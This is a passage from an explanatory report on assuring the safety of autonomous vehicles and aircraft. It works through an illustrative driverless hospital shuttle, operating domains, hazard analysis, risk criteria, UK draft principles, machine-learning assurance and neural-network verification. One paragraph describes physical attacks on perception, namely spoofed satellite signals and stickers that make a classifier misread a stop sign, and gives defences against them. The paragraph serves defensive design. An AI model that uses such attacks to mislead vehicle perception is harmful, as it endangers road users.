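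The claim about difficulty holds up much better. Engineers did not need a new science to assure MCAS. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor is an ordinary, foreseeable failure, and a conventional analysis that treated the outcome as catastrophic would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. The fix was also conventional. The revised software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once per high-angle event, and never moves the tail so far that the pilots cannot overcome it with the control column. US regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

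The guideway train is in much the same position as MCAS. No passenger can keep it out of an occupied section of track, so its signalling needs a failure rate at least as low as that of anything in the shuttle. Its engineers can realistically hope to show that it meets this requirement, because they have a finite list of situations to check.

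## Setting operating limits and acceptable risk

The shuttle's team cannot fence off the street as the railway's engineers fenced off the guideway, but they can limit where and when the shuttle runs, so they have fewer situations to check. They therefore start by writing down what the shuttle is for, the conditions in which it may run, and how much risk is tolerable in those conditions. For example, they might claim that the shuttle carries up to 12 seated passengers between the station and the hospital, without an attendant, in stated conditions, and kills fewer people per kilometre than the minibuses it replaces. Engineers can investigate this claim, although the comparison with minibuses is its most contentious part.

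### Writing the operational design domain

ISO 34503, the international standard for describing an automated vehicle's operational design domain, sorts conditions into three groups: scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed features), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). ASAM OpenODD defines a software-readable format for these descriptions. A simulator can then generate test scenes from a description, and a monitor can compare live conditions with it.

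A short, illustrative domain for the shuttle might look like this.

| Group | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | The mapped 4 km route and its two stops; dry or wet asphalt | Diversions off the map; ice, snow or standing water |
| Environmental conditions | Rain up to 4 mm an hour; visibility of at least 100 m; daylight, or darkness with street lights on | Heavier rain; fog; sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon and ahead of the vehicle |
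| Dynamic elements | Motor traffic, cyclists and pedestrians, including wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles; double-parked vans; police directing traffic; own speed up to 30 km/h | Processions and crowds that fill the road |

The team also has to decide how to treat conditions that nobody listed. Here they count as outside the operating limits, which is the cautious choice because the developer then has to justify every condition it adds.

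Each exclusion makes the service less useful. On clear winter mornings, the low-sun rule would stop shuttles in one direction for an hour or more, just when hospital staff are arriving. Some exclusions would also fail to reduce risk, because an exclusion only works if the operator can foresee the condition or the shuttle can detect it in time to stop somewhere safe. The operator can keep the shuttle in its depot when snow is forecast, but cannot prevent a police officer from stepping into a junction mid-journey.

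Suppose the team had defined the shuttle's operating domain only as "urban streets, including light rain". Test drivers log 20,000 km without a collision, of which 200 km are in rain heavier than 2 mm an hour. The operator considers 3 mm an hour light rain and runs the service in it for 50,000 km a year. At most 200 km of testing supports that use, but someone who saw only the 20,000 km total would not know this. If the shuttle then hit someone in such rain, the manufacturer could reasonably argue that it should not have been running, and the operator that it was allowed to. The vague definition would also let a developer improve its record by deciding after each failure that the conditions were outside the domain.

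Topcu and colleagues want an assurance argument to specify how sensitive it is to shifts in its context, which is impossible if conditions such as rain were never measured. The British government received similar advice after it asked in 2025 for evidence on safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which summarizes the 80 responses, reports that many respondents wanted assessors to consider the vehicle's operating domain, including whether the developer had specified its parameters in enough detail and tested the vehicle within them.

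### Finding the hazards

Once the operating domain is written down, analysts can look for hazards within it. They usually start with component failures, because the methods for analysing them are mature. In failure mode and effects analysis, they work out how each component could fail and trace the effects up through the system. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

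Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, analysts then rate each hazardous malfunction for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction matters) and controllability (how well people could avoid the harm). The three ratings determine how rigorous the development must be. Controllability is similar to c, the fraction of failures a person catches. If a family car's power brake assistance fails, the driver can press the pedal harder, but nobody in the unattended shuttle can do that, so the same part needs more rigorous development there.

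No sensor failed in Tempe, so an analysis of broken parts would not have been enough. ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the function is inadequate for the situation. Analysts look for a weakness and for a triggering condition that exposes it. For example, the shuttle's detector might have been trained on few examples of wheelchair users, and the trigger might be a wheelchair user crossing at dusk. Once the team knows about such a scenario, it can improve the detector or narrow the domain. Hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. A team can search for them by driving, simulating and studying other companies' accidents, but it can never count how many remain, so deciding when to stop requires judgement.

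Other hazards come from interactions between people and machines that are all doing their jobs. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and with what feedback. Next they take each command and consider how it could be hazardous. For the shuttle's "open doors" command, the possibilities include:

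- Nobody gives the command when it is needed, and the doors stay shut while the cabin fills with smoke.
- The doors open into a cyclist's path.
- The doors open before the shuttle has stopped.
- The doors stay open too briefly, and close on a passenger with a walking frame.

Finally, the analysts work out why each of these might happen. Suppose a remote supervisor releases the doors after checking a video feed that runs two seconds late. A cyclist approaching at 5 metres a second is 10 metres closer than the picture shows. The camera, the network and the supervisor could all meet their specifications, so a component-by-component analysis would probably miss the problem.

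The risk of attack needs separate treatment because attackers choose when to strike. In 2013 researchers from the University of Texas at Austin steered a yacht off course by feeding its navigation system false satellite signals. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier misread it in about 85 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. The frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones, so under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, analysts rate how feasible an attack is, for instance by the time, skill and equipment it would take.

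To guard against false positioning, the team could have the shuttle compare its satellite fix with wheel rotation and laser measurements of nearby buildings, and stop if they disagree by more than half a metre. To guard against altered signs, the shuttle could take speed limits and stop lines from the map and obey a sign only when it calls for more caution, so stickers on a sign could only delay it. AIAA notes that people with security skills often work separately from those who deploy autonomy, so the two groups could easily produce separate hazard lists. They need a single list, because stopping abruptly on suspicion of an attack is itself a hazard.

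Analysts conventionally rank hazards in a matrix of severity against probability. AIAA doubts that probability suits autonomous systems. A worn relay has a mean time between failures, but a trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, and a slightly different input may produce a drastically different action. AIAA concludes that the field probably needs another measure. That may go too far, because chance still partly determines which scenes the shuttle encounters, even if its response to a given scene is fixed. If the detector always misses people in dark coats against a wet road, the risk depends on how often the shuttle encounters them. That frequency is hard to estimate and changes whenever the operational design domain does.

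### From a harm to a testable requirement

The shuttle's original specification did not cover visitors who cross between parked cars outside the hospital. To cover them, the team has to turn the risk of a visitor's death into requirements that engineers can implement and test. The figures here are illustrative.

The harm is a pedestrian killed or badly injured. The hazard is the shuttle passing parked cars too fast to stop for someone who steps out. Suppose a person becomes visible T seconds before entering the shuttle's path. The shuttle takes r seconds to start braking and then slows at a metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs vr + v²/2a metres to stop, and without braking it would cover vT metres before the person enters its path. If the stopping distance is no longer than vT, the shuttle can stop for anyone who appears further ahead than that. If it keeps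 going, its front will already have passed anyone who appears nearer, though they could still walk into its side. Dividing by v and rearranging gives a speed limit:

v ≤ 2a(T − r)

If the shuttle leaves a gap of 1.5 metres beside the parked cars and an adult walks at 1.5 metres a second, T is one second. With r = 0.5 s and a = 4 m/s², the limit is 4 metres a second, or about 14 km/h. Widening the gap to 2.25 metres doubles the limit to about 29 km/h.

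The requirement could then read: "On the hospital frontage, the shuttle shall keep at least 1.5 metres from parked vehicles and travel no faster than 14 km/h. It shall start braking within 0.5 seconds of a pedestrian becoming visible, and slow at 4 metres per second squared or more on a wet road." Testers can send a dummy out from between two parked vans at walking pace and measure each quantity. The dummies should vary in appearance and behaviour, since some respondents to the British call for evidence complained that developers do not test on a diverse range.

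But the requirement depends on who the team assumes will step out. A child running at 3 metres a second halves T to half a second, which reduces the permitted speed to zero. The team could lower the shuttle's speed, ask the council to remove the parking or stop the service, but some risk remains if the shuttle passes parked cars at all.

### How much risk is acceptable

Engineers and regulators have several criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and they are less alike than they look.

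| Criterion | A system is acceptable if |
|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), Britain | Any further safety measure would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent |
| At least as good as the existing system, used on French railways | Its total risk is no higher than that of a comparable system already in service |
| Minimum endogenous mortality, Germany | It adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to any person's yearly risk of death |
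| Positive risk balance, from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving (2017) | It causes less harm overall than human drivers |
| One in a billion, civil aviation | Each catastrophic failure condition is expected less than once in a billion flight hours |

The German limit is based on the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Its designers put that rate, for children between 5 and 15, at 2 in 10,000 a year. They assumed that a person might be exposed to about 20 technical systems and allowed each one a twentieth of that rate. Children's death rates in rich countries have since fallen below the original figure, so recalculating the limit today would make it stricter.

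The aviation figure also rests on rough arithmetic. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so they divided one in 10 million by 100 to get a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each condition. This number does not transfer well to the shuttle, because it covers only failures, and the shuttle could easily kill someone with everything working. Nobody has a credible count of the shuttle's failure conditions either.

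Suppose the shuttles would replace human-driven minibuses, and either fleet would cover a million kilometres a year. About 200 people, mostly hospital staff, cross between the parked cars every day, and another 10,000 people use the route in some way.

| Illustrative risk of death | Minibuses | Shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year, everyone | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Expected deaths a year, the 200 daily crossers | 0.004 | 0.005 |
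| Yearly risk to each daily crosser | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Yearly risk to each of the other 10,000 | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 2 million |

The shuttle halves the number of deaths, so it passes both the comparison with the existing system and the positive risk balance test. It fails the minimum endogenous mortality test because each daily crosser faces two and a half times the permitted risk. The minibuses already in service also fail that test.

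A system can also meet the individual limit and fail the comparison. If the service ran only a tenth as often, and the shuttle were twice as dangerous per kilometre as a minibus, both to the crossers and to everyone else, each crosser's yearly risk would be 1 in 250,000. That is within the German limit, but replacing the minibuses would double the number of deaths. Whether a system meets an individual limit depends on how much it runs, whereas a comparison of two services doing the same work does not.

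ALARP also depends on what else someone could do to reduce the risk. Suppose moving the marked crossing to where people actually cross would cost £60,000, last 20 years and halve the crossers' risk from the shuttles. That would prevent 0.0025 deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £5,000 a year for a cost of £3,000, so the risk from the shuttles is not ALARP until someone moves the crossing. But the council owns the road, and the operator may have no power to move the crossing. Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines ALARP with an upper limit, treating a risk above about 1 in 10,000 a year to a member of the public as intolerable in nearly all circumstances. The crossers' risk is well below that limit.

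Comparisons also depend heavily on the baseline. If the shuttle were replacing the guideway train instead of the minibuses, it would almost certainly not be at least as good as the existing system. A developer who is free to choose the baseline can often determine whether the system passes, so the team should fix both the criterion and the baseline before it sees any results.

### Who bears the risk

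In the illustrative figures, the shuttle makes the journey much safer for nearly everyone, but people who cross between the parked cars become 25 per cent more likely to die. They get little in return and, unlike the passengers, who chose to board, had no say in the risk.

Cycling UK's *Self-driving vehicles* raises this objection to approving vehicles once their overall record beats that of human drivers. The charity expects software to become better at avoiding other motor vehicles long before it can predict pedestrians and cyclists, who communicate by eye contact and hand signals. Vehicle occupants would then be safer while pedestrians, cyclists, children, and older and disabled people faced more risk. The size of this gap will vary between systems, and it may be closing. The British government cites American figures for the robotaxi company Waymo that show large reductions in injury crashes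 with pedestrians and cyclists too. The argument for reporting results by group holds either way, because an overall average cannot show whether the gap exists. In an earlier consultation response, Cycling UK (2022) suggested that a less strict standard might be justified on motorways than on urban streets, which in effect ties the acceptance criterion to the operational design domain.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to argue such questions explicitly. The pattern, developed at the University of York, borrows the structure of a safety case, the evidence-based argument engineers use to justify a system's safety. Its overall claim is that using the system for a given purpose is ethically acceptable. To support that claim, a team has to argue that the system brings real benefits,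 that the remaining risk of harm is tolerable, that the system does not unduly restrict people's control over their own lives, and that these benefits, risks and restrictions are distributed fairly across the affected groups. Transparency supports the other parts of the argument, because people can't check them if the relevant facts are hidden.

For the shuttle, this means listing the passengers, people who cross its route daily, cyclists, remote supervisors, and minibus drivers who would lose their jobs, and recording what each group gains, risks and has agreed to. The record would show that the people who cross daily fare badly, and the team would have to change something or defend the arrangement. It might move the crossing, slow the shuttle there, or at least consult the people affected. The pattern does not determine how much benefit to one group justifies how much risk to another, but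 a team that uses it is unlikely to overlook a group.

In AIAA's account of aviation, the acceptable level of risk can depend heavily on the parties involved. AIAA distinguishes first parties, such as passengers, from second parties, who share the airspace, and third parties, such as bystanders on the ground. Civil rules protect all three, and airlines' excellent safety record has made tolerance for risk in commercial flight extremely low. Regulators accept more risk in firefighting or hurricane relief, partly because the crews bear much of it.

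Military operators weigh the same risks against the success of the mission. They may accept danger to other airspace users who have been warned, and they may not count danger to hostile third parties as a risk. They may concentrate risk on a small group trained to bear it, or prefer losing an aircraft to letting an enemy capture its technology. The same drone with the same failure rate could therefore be acceptable to an air force but not to a parcel company.

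The civil and military positions differ mainly over benefit and consent, and the military version of consent is sometimes weak. A pilot who receives a warning can usually fly elsewhere. Visitors who saw a sign reading "driverless vehicles operate here" would still have to get to the hospital, so the warning should not be treated as their agreement.

### The British draft safety principles

Britain is now putting these choices into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which also settles who is legally responsible for a self-driving vehicle, requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough to go on the road. Lightwood (2026) announced the draft to Parliament on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British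 Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027, subject to the consultation.

The Department for Transport's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the minimum safety standard at that of "careful and competent human drivers". The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had earlier put forward three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The department argues that careful and competent already means better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It rejected a higher standard because nobody has defined one in measurable terms, and because it wants to align with a planned United Nations regulation that uses the same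 benchmark. It also fears that extra requirements would delay vehicles that could save lives.

Ten principles describe the expected behaviour. Vehicles should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, behave predictably, improve road safety for all, interact safely with other road users, and respond safely to the emergency services. They should also operate only within their design limits and suit the territory where they run. Under the principle on emergency services, the shuttle's developer could not simply declare police officers outside its domain. Under the principle on territory, any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable places and from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This is a tougher standard than a positive risk balance against all drivers.

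The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects British deployments to be too small for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term, and police collision data to be unreliable in some areas. Collision figures also arrive too late to help officials decide whether to authorise a vehicle. This reasoning is sound for deaths, since a target would be meaningless on a route where the illustrative shuttles would kill someone about once a century. It is weaker for minor collisions and near misses, which happen much more often.

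The draft is less clear about fairness. In its explanation, the department says that a better overall safety record does not justify making any group less safe, which would rule out the illustrative shuttle. But the principle itself only requires vehicles to avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group", and the department does not define "disproportionate". A developer could argue that 25 per cent more risk for 200 people is proportionate if total deaths fall by half. In the 2025 call for evidence, 85 per cent of those who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness, but none of the 65 organisations that responded was a disability group.

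Opinion on the standard has been divided for years. When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. In the 2025 call for evidence, some respondents thought it too low because it seemed to accept the current number of road deaths, while others considered it a realistic balance. Responding to the 2026 draft, the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT, 2026) argued that automated vehicles should do more than match good drivers and should measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries.

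The evidence that they will do so in Britain is still indirect. The department cites Waymo's American record, including an 85 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but acknowledges that the findings concern one operator and may not apply to other companies or future British services. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that results from American cities would apply to London's complex roads. That caution is reasonable, since the draft itself expects comparisons to come from similar places. It is a reason to collect British evidence, but it does not show that the vehicles would do worse.

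*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology trade body ITS UK, supports the draft but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The hospital frontage shows why these matter. Some respondents in 2025 cited 1.6 seconds as the time that courts consider reasonable for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond. With r at 1.6 and T at one second, the speed formula gives a negative answer, so even a good driver cannot rely on reacting to someone who steps out from between the cars. Good drivers slow down early, leave more room and watch for feet under the parked cars, but they may still occasionally hit someone without having driven carelessly. A shuttle that starts braking in half a second could match their record with much less caution, or do far better with the same caution. Under the current draft,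 a developer could reasonably claim that either approach meets the standard.

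## Verifying components that learn from data

Along the hospital frontage, the shuttle must start braking within half a second of a pedestrian becoming visible. Engineers can check much of this requirement in the usual way, because the brakes and the code that commands them follow written rules. But the pedestrian detector is a neural network, which turns a camera image into an answer by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units (neurons). Its settings (weights) come from training on labelled images.

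### Why engineers cannot trace a requirement to the code

Engineers who write flight software under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to a requirement. They also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Code that the tests never run suggests a missing test or a function that no requirement calls for.

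Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither check works for a neural network. The program that runs a detector is mostly a routine that multiplies and adds, and the same routine could run a network that reads handwriting. The weights make it a pedestrian detector, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement "notice people in wheelchairs". Coverage does not help either, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one photograph of an empty road could give the shuttle's detector 100 per cent coverage.

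Aviation regulators want "learning assurance" for components that learn from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term for the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and handles new inputs. Engineers trace a requirement to a set of images, the images to a recorded training run, and the run to one version of the network and its test results.

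For the shuttle, such a trail might show that the training set included 4,000 images of wheelchair users, and that version 17 of the network detected 96 per cent of the wheelchair users in a separate test set. It would not show how the network recognises them. The assurance argument therefore has to rely more on tests than it does for the train's controller.

### York's process from start to finish

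*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process for assuring components that learn from data. Each stage ends in a written argument supported by evidence, and the team can return to an earlier stage if a result is bad. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking component, puts the full set of evidence at 34 documents and other items.

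The work starts with the whole vehicle. Before choosing a learning method, the team decides what the shuttle needs from its detector, and takes account of help from elsewhere. If a radar also detects pedestrians, for example, the camera's detector has less to do. Suppose the team requires the detector to report anyone who steps out from between parked cars within 0.2 seconds, which leaves 0.3 seconds for the planner and the brakes. (All the shuttle's figures here are illustrative.)

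The team then turns this into quantities it can measure on the network. Hawkins and colleagues give examples such as locating a person within five pixels of their true position, and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. They acknowledge a "semantic gap" between what people mean by safe perception and what such numbers measure. A single accuracy figure also counts all mistakes equally, although misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

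The accuracy of 0.93 for detecting a child applies to one image, and a vehicle can combine several. If a detector finds a person in 80 per cent of images and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five images finds them 94 per cent of the time. In practice, the errors are rarely independent. A detector that misses a dark coat against a wet road in one image will probably miss it in all five. At 25 images a second, the vote would also use up the whole 0.2 seconds.

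Because a network learns from whatever its data contain, the data need requirements too. AMLAS asks for four properties.

| Property | What the shuttle's team might require |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The camera that took the images sat at the same height and angle as the shuttle's |
| Completeness | The images cover the combinations of light, rain and partly hidden people that the operational design domain allows |
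| Accuracy | Each label marks the part of the pedestrian nearest the road |
| Balance | Wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles appear often enough for the network to learn them |

The number of cases a complete dataset must cover grows quickly. For a system that reads 43 road signs, Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and concealment, and a team that leaves some of them out of its data has to justify doing so. To show the risk of unbalanced data, they cite a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure that was trained on records that were 93.6 per cent male. They also cite an eye-disease model whose error rate fell by 30 per cent when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote, so poor labels can distort test results as well as training.

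The team divides its data into three sets. Developers train the network on the first and try out candidate versions on the second. A separate group collects the third set, the verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the network fail, and doesn't show this data to the developers. If the developers saw those images, they could train the network to handle them without making it any better at similar scenes.

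During training, the developers keep a log of their choices and the reasons for them. If the detector does badly in bright sunlight, they will probably have to collect more sunny images and retrain it, because they cannot repair a failure by editing a line of code. Retraining may change how the detector behaves in the rain. They may also have to choose between a version that is better at detecting cyclists and one that is better at detecting pedestrians.

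The independent group then checks each safety requirement by testing, formal proof or both. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a network that predicts stopping distances and gives safe answers at every tested combination of temperature, humidity and rainfall except three. The group would have to test more densely around those three, because nobody can tell from the network's weights how far the unsafe region extends.

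In the last stage, engineers install the network on the vehicle's own computer and test the whole system. They also list the errors they expect and design the system to handle them. For example, the planner can keep tracking a pedestrian whom the detector loses for a few frames, because people do not vanish. Uber's software did nearly the opposite in Tempe when it discarded the woman's earlier positions. If the safety argument assumes daylight, something also has to monitor light levels during operation.

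AMLAS mainly covers networks that developers train on labelled data and then freeze. It takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given, so it will not catch hazards that the team missed earlier. It also sets no thresholds, so two teams could both follow it faithfully and produce detectors of very different quality. An assessor would have to compare the detectors' performance figures to tell which was better.

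### Standards for cars and aircraft

Carmakers can work from ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO issued in December 2024. It covers most of the same topics as AMLAS, from safety requirements and data to testing and monitoring after release. It supplements ISO 26262, which addresses malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which addresses functions that are inadequate even when nothing malfunctions. It is a "publicly available specification", so it needed less agreement than a full international standard, and ISO has to review it within three years. Developers set their own numerical targets.

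Aviation is moving more slowly, partly because a regulator has to approve each design. The most important difference between the European and American approaches is that EASA wants general guidance in place before it approves applications. In one of its objectives, EASA asks developers for a measurable limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it, which is difficult to supply.

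EASA will also initially exclude learned components from software levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. Aviation grades software by the worst effect of its failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). This protection depends on correct grading. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which corresponds to level C, outside the exclusion.

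The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes meets the rules. The network replaces a slower calculation, and the pilot decides whether to take its advice, so it is assigned only level D. Collins had to document the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results.

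European and American engineers are also writing a joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. It adds a cycle of data management, training and verification to the normal development process. The FAA worries that the draft focuses on how developers work and not enough on the network they deliver. It would prefer measured properties of the network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This criticism is fair because a careful process can still produce a poor detector. But a measured error rate is only as reliable as the test data, which the process controls.

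| Document | Scope | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| EASA's first regulatory proposal | AI that assists people or works alongside them | Consultation opened in November 2025 |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Draft; comments were due by 12 August 2026 |
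| FAA roadmap and project agreements | Case by case, starting with low-risk uses | Roadmap published in 2024; no detailed general rules in it |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Learned components at levels C and D | Draft |

AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported the European proposal on 12 November. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026, applying the framework to particular parts of aviation, and to address generative AI later. The draft concept paper goes further by covering operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

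The joint standard has been delayed repeatedly. When EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026, with documents on use cases and reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027. The standard will not cover a component like the shuttle's pedestrian detector, whose failure can kill.

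### How to prove something about a network

A test checks one input at a time. In formal verification, engineers try to prove that for every input x in an infinite set X, the network's output f(x) lies in a safe set Y. They can also search X for a counterexample, an input whose output falls outside Y.

Most networks that engineers verify use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two ReLU neurons:

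y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose that y is safe up to 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each part and adds the ranges. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method puts y between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove that y is safe. The true range is 0 to 1, because x and −x cannot both be positive. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs.

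Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives a value between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the first gives a value between 0 and 1 and the second gives 0, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.5.

Another method avoids the split by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. In deep networks these bounds are usually too loose to finish the proof, so the best tools use them first and split only where necessary. Splitting on every neuron would be infeasible, because 300 neurons that can each be on or off give about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

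### From ACAS Xu to current tools

ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, gave researchers a realistic early problem in verifying neural networks. Engineers had built a version from 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and produces a score for each of five possible advisories. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to check whether the networks satisfied them. One property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

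The same properties are now part of an annual contest, with a limit of 116 seconds for each check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

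Judging by network size alone exaggerates the progress, because the difficulty of a proof also depends heavily on how much the input may vary. Only 18 problems used that network, and some of them allowed just one pixel to change. The object-detection problems used a reduced network and images 52 pixels square, much smaller than those from a vehicle's camera.

Most of the image problems concern robustness. In these, X is the set of images that differ from a given photograph by no more than a small amount in each pixel, and Y is the set of outputs that keep the right label. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs, and the permitted change is a fraction of the full brightness range.

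| Photographs | Permitted change per pixel | Right on the original photographs | Provably right under every permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Making a network provably robust tends to reduce its accuracy, and verifying it can take a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 network built to withstand the larger change misclassifies more than two-fifths of ordinary photographs, which would make it useless in a shuttle. Even for networks like these, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5 per cent of 60,000 checks within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

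An assessor also has to ask whether the tool's results are correct. One contestant, NeuralSAT, returned 94 incorrect results, or counterexamples it could not back up, and even the winner returned one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the vehicle's computer rounds numbers, so an input very close to the limit may fail on the road even though it passed in the proof.

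A tool called vibecheck took second place, settling 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Deciding what to verify may therefore soon be harder than building a strong verifier.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Engineers could write the ACAS Xu properties because the inputs are quantities such as distance and angle. A few inequalities on these can define "straight ahead and approaching". The shuttle's detector receives pixels, and its team wants to prove that it reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one. The team would need a mathematical definition of X, the set of all pixel patterns that show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, and a team that had it would have little need to train a detector.

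Robustness proofs avoid the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled. But if the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than 8/255, and the proof no longer applies. Hawkins and colleagues similarly point out that users who know a network tolerates a pixel change of 0.06 still know little about how it will perform in rain.

One way around this is to prove something about the vehicle's movement instead. Such a proof is "closed-loop" because it covers the full cycle in which the network steers the vehicle and the movement changes the next image. A VNN-COMP benchmark provides a starting point for such proofs with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Researchers trained a second network, a generator, to produce the image the camera would capture from a given position, and joined it to the steering network.

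The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. Engineers can therefore write requirements in metres and degrees. The benchmark tests whether the steering command always stays within a stated band around a simple linear formula. If it does, engineers could use the formula and the band to work out where the aircraft might go. The weakness is that the proof covers only what the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a puddle that reflects the sky. A generator could plausibly cover a painted line on tarmac, but it is hard to see how one could cover everything that happens outside a hospital.

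Engineers can also write a contract for the detector that states what it guarantees and under what assumptions, without modelling pixels. The shuttle's contract might be "In daylight and rain up to 4 mm an hour, the detector reports every pedestrian within 0.2 seconds of their becoming visible." The team can then prove that the planner and brakes are safe if the detector meets the contract. It can also calculate how much a weaker contract would slow the shuttle. Suppose the detector needs 0.4 seconds, which raises the shuttle's total reaction time, r, from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. The pedestrian enters the shuttle's path one second (T) after becoming visible. With braking (a) at 4 metres per second squared, the speed limit beside the parked cars, 2a(T − r), falls from 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 metres a second (about 14 km/h) to 2 × 4 × 0.3 = 2.4 metres a second (about 9 km/h).

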